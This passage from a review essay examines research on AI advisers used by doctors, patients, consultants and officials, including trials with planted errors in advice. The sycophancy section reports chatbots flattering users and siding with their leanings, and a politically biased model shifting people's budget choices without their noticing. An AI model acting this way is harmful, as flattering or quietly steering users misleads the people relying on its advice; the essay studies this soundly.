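Claude Opus 4.7 then scored every answer from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group. A vague "please consider carefully" scored 1. In a second experiment, Okumura repeated the practical questions and followed each answer with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table gives the share of cautious answers.

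| Model | Academic question | Practical question | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The models were able to identify the problem, since they did so almost every time on the academic questions. Okumura argues that they leave out the doubts when someone wants a recommendation because they lean toward being helpful.

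A simpler explanation may be that the models discussed causation mainly because the prompts told them to. The academic version told them to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the follow-up used the same phrase. A fairer comparison would use an academic question that doesn't mention causes. Either way, an official who doesn't ask about causes may get an answer that doesn't discuss them.

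Nearly all the caution in the practical answers came from one scenario, in which the question was how the company should judge whether to introduce AI. Of the 40 answers to that question, 34 were cautious. The other five scenarios were requests for things like an effective way to explain the plan, and only one of their 200 answers was cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and the six scenarios also differed in content, so the form of the question may not be the only reason. The pattern still suggests an easy precaution. An official who has read that towns with good bus lines have higher incomes could ask how to judge that evidence before asking for a speech in favor of a bus line.

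The study has other limits. All the prompts were in Japanese, and none concerned medicine or city planning. One of the tested models scored the answers. The only human check was by Okumura, who rated 50 answers, all from Claude Opus 4.7, and agreed with the AI's scores in 90% of cases. Every scenario also called for caution, so a model that warned about everything would have got a perfect score. The follow-up sentence might make a model doubt a well-run medical trial just as readily as a weak correlation.

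### The same question in different words

Okumura's results also show why repeating a question may not help. The practical questions covered 24 combinations of model and scenario, with ten runs each. In 22 combinations, either all ten answers were cautious or none were. A manager who asked several times in the same words would usually have got the same omission each time, and might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

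The same was true in He's study of known policies, where repeating a question hardly helped but changing the prompt made a large difference.

Rewording a question is therefore a better check than repeating it. The official could ask why the district needs a bus line and then, in a new conversation, why it doesn't. If the adviser makes an equally confident case each time, its answers depend more on how she worded the question than on the district.

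Systems that carry out tasks in many steps vary more from run to run. A small difference in an early step can change everything after it. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a November 2026 test with emails, calendars and receipts, in which each system tried every task three times under identical conditions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. A system that succeeds in 65% of its attempts would pass all three runs on 65% of tasks if it always behaved the same way, but on only 27% if the runs were independent. Results could also vary for a doctor who works through a case with an AI adviser over twenty messages, even if the adviser's answers to single questions are stable.

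Anyone testing the effect of wording has to separate it from this kind of chance variation. Suppose a model recommends a clinic in eight of ten runs with the original question and in seven of ten with a paraphrase. That difference could easily be chance. If the model recommended the clinic in only one of ten runs with the paraphrase, the wording would almost certainly be responsible.

### Questions that join two fields

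A broad adviser is useful mainly because it can answer questions that no single specialist covers, such as how a new bus line will affect residents' health. Tests that score each field separately don't measure how well it does this. The models in UPBench scored highest on disciplines related to planning, but knowing facts from a related field is different from applying them to a plan.

Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business, and it designed a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects cities are planning. For the first issue, the model read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. The work is impressive and spans several fields, but a single demonstration can't show how often such work contains mistakes.

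The mistakes may be in how the adviser combines findings from different fields, which specialists are least likely to check. Suppose it forecasts that the bus line will attract 1,500 riders a day, and that each will walk ten minutes to and from the stops. It concludes that residents will get 15,000 more minutes of exercise a day. Both forecasts are right, but only 900 of the riders used to drive. The other 600 used to walk or cycle for 25 minutes, so each of them now gets 15 minutes less exercise. The former drivers gain 9,000 minutes and the former walkers and cyclists lose 9,000, so the total doesn't change.

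The AI adviser did not account for how the riders had traveled before. A transport planner could check and approve the ridership, and a doctor could confirm that ten minutes of walking is good for people, yet both could miss this error. Having the adviser decline when unsure wouldn't help much either, because it had both facts right.

Testers could measure this by asking the transport part of each question alone, the health part alone, and then both together. If a model is right on 90% of the transport parts and 90% of the health parts, and its errors are independent, it should get both parts right in 81% of cases. If it answers only 60% of the combined questions correctly, the 21-point gap is the accuracy it loses when it has to combine the two fields. The reference answers would have to come from people who know both fields, or from a transport planner and a doctor working through each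 case together.

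## Experiments in which doctors receive AI advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether doctors diagnose better with an AI adviser. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources.

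For each case, the doctors named up to three possible diseases, listed the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

The trial is weaker evidence against AI advice than those figures suggest. The estimated gain was 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, and the team had recruited only enough doctors to detect a difference of about 8. The scoring may also explain part of GPT-4's own lead, because it gave no points for findings that a doctor left out. Doctors with ten minutes per case may have skipped the tedious work of writing out every relevant finding, which an LLM does easily.

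Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors might have got more out of GPT-4 with better prompts. This is plausible, since 29 of the 50 used LLMs less than once a month, if at all. But Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, describe a later analysis of doctors' chat logs in which no prompting style was associated with higher scores. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others copied parts of it, summarized it or typed short searches. Perhaps many doctors saw the right answer but didn't adopt it. Goh and colleagues couldn't check, because the doctors hadn't recorded an answer before consulting GPT-4.

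### Larger gains in later trials

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial that began one day after the first and also used GPT-4. In it, 92 doctors answered questions with no single right answer about how to manage the patients in five cases. Barone and colleagues report that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and that doctors using it spent about two minutes longer on each case. This interval overlaps with the first trial's, so the two results may be consistent.

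A trial in Pakistan found a much larger gain. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors worked through up to six cases in 2024 and 2025. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. All of them had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial. Because every doctor was trained, the trial can't show how much the training contributed. The doctors also had more room to improve than the Americans, who scored 74% without any AI.

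*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, most of them French kidney specialists, could name three diagnoses for each case. The correct diagnosis was among them in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. The group without AI had no other resources, which probably made the gain larger than it would be in a hospital.

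Bentegeac and colleagues compare their result with that of *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. In that trial, the AI gave either a first or a second opinion. In the table of these trials, the first three rows give reasoning scores and the last gives the share of cases diagnosed correctly, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
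|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, customized GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| First Lahore trial, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Access to the AI closed about a ninth of the gap between the doctors and the model in the first trial, and between roughly half and 70% of it in the three later trials. It is unclear why, because the later trials differed from the first in the model, the training, the way the advice appeared and the resources of the comparison group.

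In every row, the AI alone outscored the doctors who used it. But LUMS reports that doctors with GPT-4o beat the model in 31% of cases in the first Lahore trial. The trial's lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, said these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed.

In the kidney trial, the measured gain from AI advice depends on which answers are compared. Doctors in the AI group answered each case before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, and 25.4% of these first answers were correct, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. After seeing the advice, the AI group scored 32 percentage points higher than on its first answers, but 20 points higher than the group without AI. The AI group may have been weaker by chance, or its doctors may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming.

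The same doubt applies to *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), in which the accuracy of 42 orthopedic doctors rose by about 25 points after they saw answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The doctors answered the same 40 cases twice on the same day, with no comparison group.

In meta-analyses from 2026, doctors with an LLM diagnosed better on average than doctors without one, according to a summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*. The effect varied with the model and type of case. The meta-analyses also found a substantial risk of publication bias, so trials with disappointing results may be missing from the literature.

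### Advice with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, the Lahore researchers tested what happens when the AI is wrong, which an average gain doesn't show. Their trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to look at a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

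Half of the doctors received the model's six recommendations unchanged. The other half received them after the researchers had planted errors in three. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

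Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. The simple gap is 11.6 points, but the reported effect is 14.0 (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups. With only 22 doctors in each group, chance can easily give one group slightly stronger doctors or easier cases. The adjustment implies that the group with planted errors had some such advantage, worth about 2.4 points. By the model's estimate, these doctors would have scored about 87% without the errors.

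That figure averages all six vignettes, although only three had planted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points on each.

Because chance decided which doctors got the errors, the trial is good evidence that wrong advice caused the lower scores. It says nothing about how often ChatGPT-4o makes such errors by itself, since the researchers chose to put them in half of the vignettes. Natural errors may also do more or less damage than planted ones, for several reasons:

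- A model tends to go wrong on confusing cases, which doctors often get wrong too, and a doctor who is already wrong has no right answer to lose. Researchers can plant an error in a case that most doctors would have solved.
- When a model goes wrong by itself, the rest of its answer usually fits the mistake. An error that someone has edited into a correct answer may clash with the text around it, which makes it easier to spot.
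- A doctor who has caught one mistake may read the next recommendation more carefully. With errors in half of the vignettes, this could happen within the hour. A doctor whose adviser errs once a month may have stopped checking by then.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether half-wrong advice is worse than none. The 73.3% can't be compared with the 42.6% that doctors scored without AI in the first Lahore trial, because the two trials' scores aren't on the same scale. Trained doctors with unaltered GPT-4o scored 71.4% in that trial and 84.9% in this one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test by the university's team of whether warning signals reduce the loss.

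### Adoption and resistance in the CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (August 2026) measured both doctors' adoption of AI advice and their resistance to it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an adviser that searches skin disease guidelines and a textbook, passes the most relevant passages to an LLM, and shows the LLM's answer with the passages it used.

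Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could keep or change their original choice.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. The published counts also reveal who was right at the start:

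| Right at first | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctor and CORA | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |

The adoption rate was 64.3% (110 of 171) and the resistance rate 64.6% (31 of 48). Doctors abandoned 23 right answers, 17 of them after wrong advice. In the other six cases, CORA had agreed with the right answer.

These doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When CORA disagreed with them, they gave up their own answer in 64% of cases where CORA was right and 35% of cases where CORA was wrong. The two figures were almost equal for the hotel-review judges in the study by Schemmer and colleagues. But CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the doctors would have done better by always following its advice.

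The gain of 11.8 points is another before-and-after figure, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that some of it could come from doctors thinking about the question again. The last row of the table suggests that this effect was small. If a second look had often been enough to fix a mistake, doctors should have corrected at least a few of the 44 wrong answers where CORA was also wrong, but they corrected none. Those questions may have been unusually hard, however, and the gain would still be exaggerated if doctors put little effort into their first answers.

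Adoption was lower in the kidney trial, where doctors corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers (47.8%) for which GPT-5 had offered the right one. Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a doctor saw a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at first, including those that GPT-5 agreed with. If GPT-5 was wrong about as often on these cases as on the rest, it contradicted only about 16 of the 69, and probably fewer if these were the easier cases. One changed answer among so few is weak evidence about how doctors respond to wrong advice.

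### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

In the CORA study, seeing a source usually helped doctors check the AI's advice. But when the advice was wrong and the source seemed to support it, doctors did much worse with the source than without it.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
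| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Of the 17 right answers that doctors lost to wrong advice, 15 were cases where a source seemed to back it.

There was some reason to rely on the sources. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a passage can be accurate and relevant without proving the answer. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the three-week fever suspects an infected heart valve, and the adviser answers "lupus" and shows a textbook passage saying that lupus can cause fever, weight loss and heart murmurs. The passage is true and fits the patient, but it gives no reason to prefer lupus, because an infected valve can cause the same three things.

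The fall in resistance from 92% to 34.8% is based on only 48 decisions. The confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 17% to 53%, and the interval for the higher figure starts at 79%. Because the two don't overlap, the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

It is also unclear whether perceived support from the sources caused doctors to adopt CORA's answers. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge the sources after seeing CORA's answer, rather than assigning good and bad sources at random. A doctor who was unsure of her first choice and found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the source supported it. She might have switched even without a source. In the abstract, they write that perceived support "increased" adoption, a causal claim that the design can't establish, though in the discussion they call the estimates of harm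 observational. They propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

The study differs from ordinary use in other ways. The doctors saw the text of each source but not its title. Seeing the name of a respected guideline might have made them more trusting. The study also drew its questions only from those for which CORA's search had found enough material, fewer than half of the original collection.

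The adviser ran on Llama-4 Scout, which Chanda and colleagues chose because a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patient data there. It isn't among the strongest models; with the same search system, GPT-5 answered 93.0% of the larger question set correctly. A better model would contradict fewer of the doctors' right answers, but the study doesn't show whether doctors would resist its remaining errors more or less often.

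### Does experience protect doctors?

The largest of these experiments seems at first to show that wrong advice hardly affects doctors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed each of 153 primary care doctors 12 photographs of skin conditions. The advice came from an image classifier that was right about 79% of the time. Some doctors saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar pictures or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

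The share of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses that were correct rose from 11.5% to about 33%. When the classifier was wrong, their accuracy barely changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance".

But doctors who are right 11.5% of the time rarely have a correct diagnosis that wrong advice could change. The 153 doctors saw about 380 wrong predictions in total. At their usual accuracy, they would have diagnosed about 44 of those photographs correctly on their own, or about 11 for each of the four kinds of advice. Measuring accuracy also misses cases where a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's different wrong one, because both count as errors. That is over-trust too, and it could lead to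 the patient getting the wrong treatment.

There is better evidence that experience reduces doctors' deference to AI without eliminating it. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that the students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists, who could rate many mammograms correctly on their own, were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced group rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced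 group's accuracy was almost halved when the suggestion was wrong.

Even experienced doctors may defer more to an AI if they see its prediction before forming their own view. Xu and colleagues found that, among doctors who also read GPT-4V's explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first. This measure of deference is imperfect because it also counts doctors who ignore the AI but can't identify the difficult photographs. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy.

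### When the benefit outweighs the harm

In the first Lahore trial and the CORA study, doctors received the AI's normal mixture of right and wrong answers. Most of the answers were right, so the doctors benefited. In the automation bias trial, the researchers made at least half of one group's recommendations wrong, and those doctors did worse than colleagues who received better advice. Doctors could have used the advice in the same way in all three studies and still produced these different results.

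The CORA rates can be used to estimate roughly when AI advice would raise doctors' accuracy and when it would lower it. The table gives the estimated change in percentage points, calculated with the joint-accuracy formula. It assumes that doctors alone are right 70.8% of the time and that their errors are unrelated to the adviser's. The middle column uses the overall adoption and resistance rates, and the right-hand column uses the rates for answers that a source seemed to support.

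| How often the adviser is right | At CORA's overall rates | If every answer seemed well supported |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +16.6 | +19.0 |
| 87.5% | +13.3 | +13.9 |
| 70% | +5.6 | +1.9 |
| 50% | −3.1 | −11.9 |

At the overall rates, advice helps only when the adviser is right more than about 57% of the time. If every answer seems well supported, the threshold rises to about 67%. Real doctors would probably come to trust an adviser less if it was wrong half the time, so the bottom row may be too pessimistic.

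In the row for 87.5%, CORA's own accuracy, convincing sources change the net gain by less than one percentage point. But in 1,000 decisions, doctors would correct 196 wrong answers instead of 164, and lose 58 right ones instead of 31. A hospital that tracked only its doctors' average accuracy would see almost no difference, even though nearly twice as many patients would have a doctor who abandoned the right diagnosis after seeing the AI's advice.

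## Experiments with the public, consultants and officials

Doctors can describe a case properly and usually have some idea whether an answer fits it, but someone who types "bad headache" into a chatbot may be unable to do either. An official asking about sewers or hospitals is in the same position, because her training covers only some of what a council decides.

### People with a medical problem at home

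In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they had a medical problem, using ten scenarios written by three doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. They got credit for the list if it included at least one condition that four other doctors had named as relevant.

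Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a user | Chose the right action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
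| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people using these models did much worse. None of the three groups named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of cases or chose the right action in more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users, which works out at roughly 45% of cases.

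The middle column of the table helps show where information was lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they read the whole scenario but only 69% of the time in conversation, a drop of 26 percentage points before the user had decided anything. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

To explain the earlier loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one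 to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The later loss happened because users chose poorly among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some of the loss comes from the scoring, since a shorter list has fewer chances to include a relevant condition. But a worried person does have to narrow the list down, and these users got little help with that from the conversations.

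The study ran between August and October 2024, and the three models it tested are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Better medical knowledge could hardly help users name conditions, because the models already named them correctly 95% of the time when they had all the facts. To help with this, a newer model would have to ask for the missing symptoms and make clear which suggestion mattered most. Advice on what to do had more room for improvement, because even a user who always followed the model's own best answer would have been right only 56% of the time.

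The participants were also acting as patients. They worked from a page of text rather than their own symptoms, so they couldn't answer questions that the text didn't cover, and they had less reason than real patients to care about the answer.

The team also had an AI model play the patient in 300 conversations, a potentially cheaper way to find such problems. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. They did badly in different scenarios from the real people, so the simulation was a poor guide to where the chatbot would fail.

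### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested the expectation that professionals are harder to mislead in their own field. Their experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, involved 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4.

About half of the consultants worked on developing and launching a new product, a job the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. Those with AI completed about 12% more of the 18 subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task gained the most.

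The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete but was misleading without details from the interviews. The researchers had chosen this task because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI.

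The size of that loss depends on the choice of task, as it did when researchers planted errors in advice to doctors. A current model might well spot the clue in the interviews, so the 19 points are not an estimate of AI's effect on consulting work today. The way the consultants went wrong may persist longer. Most of them could have solved the problem without help, and they had all the evidence in front of them. Graders also gave higher marks to the written recommendations of consultants who used AI, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager reading one would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

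Both of the consultants' assignments were ordinary business problems, and nothing obvious showed that GPT-4 was unsuited to one of them. An official faces the same difficulty when an AI summarizes a housing report well and then misreads the budget.

### Advice that leans the user's way

Sycophancy could make all this worse by giving people more reasons for what they already wanted to do. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether it does in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, estimating a tax bill, and rating their support for a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

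Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. For some conversations, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to make participants feel confident about their leaning.

Even without that instruction, the chatbot was sycophantic. It tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it ended up further from their first inclination than people who had no conversation. The gap between the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. For example, if people inclined to be generous would otherwise have given a stranger $2 and the rest $1, the difference would shrink from $1 to about 79 cents.

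Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The most likely reason it didn't is that 38% of its arguments still went against the user. Someone who leans toward a choice has usually thought of the reasons for it, so a reason against it is more likely to be new. On tasks with a right answer, people also made somewhat smaller errors after a conversation, which suggests that they were learning something.

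Sycophancy still had an effect. When the chatbot had instructions to build confidence, 77% of its arguments supported the user, and users hardly moved away from their first inclinations. They were more certain of their choices than users of the ordinary chatbot, but their errors had shrunk less, though this difference was not always statistically significant. A council that chose between advisers by how sure its members felt afterwards might therefore pick the worse one.

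The study gives less information about public policy because it included only one policy question. Each of the three groups gave roughly 170 answers to it, too few for its result alone to support firm conclusions. The overall pattern was similar for moral and non-moral tasks, and for tasks with and without a right answer.

Less disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. On a question of values, people may move closer together because they have considered more arguments or because they have all absorbed one model's preferences. An experiment by Fisher and colleagues suggests that the second is possible. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who talked to a politically biased model shifted their division of public money toward its bias, whatever their own party, and mostly didn't notice. An adviser with steady preferences of its own may therefore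 be more of a problem for an official than one that flatters her, especially if many other councils consult it too.

### Asking the AI to make the judgment

People can also deliberately leave the final judgment to an AI. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) call this "oracle" use and distinguish it from asking for help with judging. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is requesting a verdict, while one who asks what might make a manager's criticism fair or unfair still has to reach their own. The team also counts requests to interpret someone's behavior, choose an action or write a personal message from scratch as oracle use.

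Fifty-two people who regularly asked ChatGPT or Claude about personal matters donated the classifications of about 141,000 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of their subjective personal questions that asked for a judgment, decision or script rose steadily over that period. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the kind of request they made most often. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they wanted to rely on AI less in this way.

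An experiment with 520 other people tested whether they treat an AI differently from a person. Each exchanged messages with a partner about a real work or relationship decision. The partner was always an AI, but only some participants knew this, while others thought it was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the known AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may come from the way the AI wrote when it was imitating a person.

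The adviser's behavior also mattered. In a three-week study of 1,015 people, requests for a verdict ("oracle requests") made up 5.4% of messages to a chatbot that affirmed its users, 5.5% to one that contradicted them and 4.4% to a balanced one. A chatbot that contradicts its users is therefore not an obvious solution, since people may start asking it for verdicts.

None of this shows that people made worse decisions. The category is also broad, and includes asking for a text message to cancel a meeting, which is hardly giving up one's judgment. But the distinction is useful for the city council. If the council asks "Should we build the school or the sewer first?", it leaves the adviser to decide how much flooding matters compared with crowded classrooms. It could instead ask what each order of building would mean for families on low ground and for children starting school, and make that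 judgment itself.

Users may not reward an adviser for this restraint. The team showed pairs of answers to 200 people, who preferred the ones that gave a verdict but said the others would be better for developing their own interpretation. A company that trains its adviser on immediate preferences would then be training it to decide for people, which is close to the commercial pressure Drexler worried about.

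### When an organization stands behind the answer

Many people will meet an AI adviser on the website of a hospital, an airline or a city, where they may assume someone has checked the answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how users respond when such advisers invent information. They found very few direct studies, so most of their evidence comes from related experiments on search tools, quizzes and simulated advice.

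The review distinguishes between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and relying on it. Suppose a city's chatbot tells a resident that she doesn't need a permit for a garden wall. She could doubt this and build anyway, or check the wrong page of the building code and feel reassured. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review's table measured whether people relied on the answer, but only two looked at whether they were suspicious of it. When people in the other studies rejected a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they had noticed the error or simply distrusted the system.

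User satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. In one of the studies, people choosing a car enjoyed using an LLM-based search tool more than ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A city that surveyed its chatbot's users could likewise get high ratings even if the chatbot gave bad advice.

Blanchard and colleagues could not establish whether an official logo makes people check less, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. In at least one case, the legal responsibility is clearer. After Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

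### Officials and the advice they already agree with

Experiments with officials have often used software that makes one kind of prediction, rather than a broad-knowledge AI. *'Just like I thought'* describes a test in which Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional intuition. Adding an explanation made no difference to their trust.

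This protects the public when the software is wrong and the officer is right. It also means good advice changes little, because the officer ignores it when she needs it. If she wrongly believes that one neighborhood accounts for most burglaries, accurate software won't change her mind.

Two experiments on judging schoolteachers tested for similar selectivity. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They followed an algorithm's predictions about as readily as a human expert's. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. So an algorithm with no ethnic bias could still contribute to biased decisions if people act on its warnings about minority teachers more often than its warnings about other teachers.

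Those participants were not officials, however. When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they again found no special deference to the algorithm, but they did not find that the civil servants followed advice selectively. The repeat came soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to check childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants unusually careful. This work therefore does not prove that officials follow advice selectively, although the police experiment gives some support for that.

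The general chatbots that officials now use may have different effects. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate AI use in the public sector, largely because individual workers have adopted them. In a field experiment with this kind of tool, described in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), the benefit depended on the task, as it did with the consultants. The weaker half of the participants gained most, though the stronger half still worked considerably faster. The paper warns against relying on AI for complex analysis, but calls for larger samples and a wider range of tasks. Its results therefore give little basis for deciding which jobs a planning department should give to an AI.

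### What expertise changes

Experts seem to be much better than lay users at keeping a right answer from an adviser. In the CORA study of skin doctors, CORA was right in 644 decisions, and the doctors' final answer was right in 577 of those (90%). In the study by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of users' final answers included one. Even if all of those came from the chatbot, users kept a relevant condition only about half of the time when it mentioned one.

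That comparison exaggerates the value of expertise. Many of the doctors already had the right answer before they saw CORA's, and CORA chose one option from a short list, while the chatbots mentioned several conditions during a conversation. Still, doctors know which symptoms to report, and the transcripts show that this is important.

Expertise brings its own problems. The police officers filtered the advice through their firm opinions. The consultants had the skill to solve the brand problem but did worse at it with GPT-4's help. Like the doctors who received planted errors, they could be led away from right answers they would have reached alone. Lay users often wouldn't have reached those answers anyway.

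A person using a broad adviser can be an expert on one question and a lay user on the next. A city official who knows the district will notice if the system proposes a bus stop on the wrong side of the railway. But when she asks about the sewer main, she may not think to mention that groundwater leaks into the old pipes. If the adviser then suggests three possible widths, she has little more basis for choosing among them than the participant with the imaginary headache had for choosing what to do.

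## Trials of AI advice in working clinics

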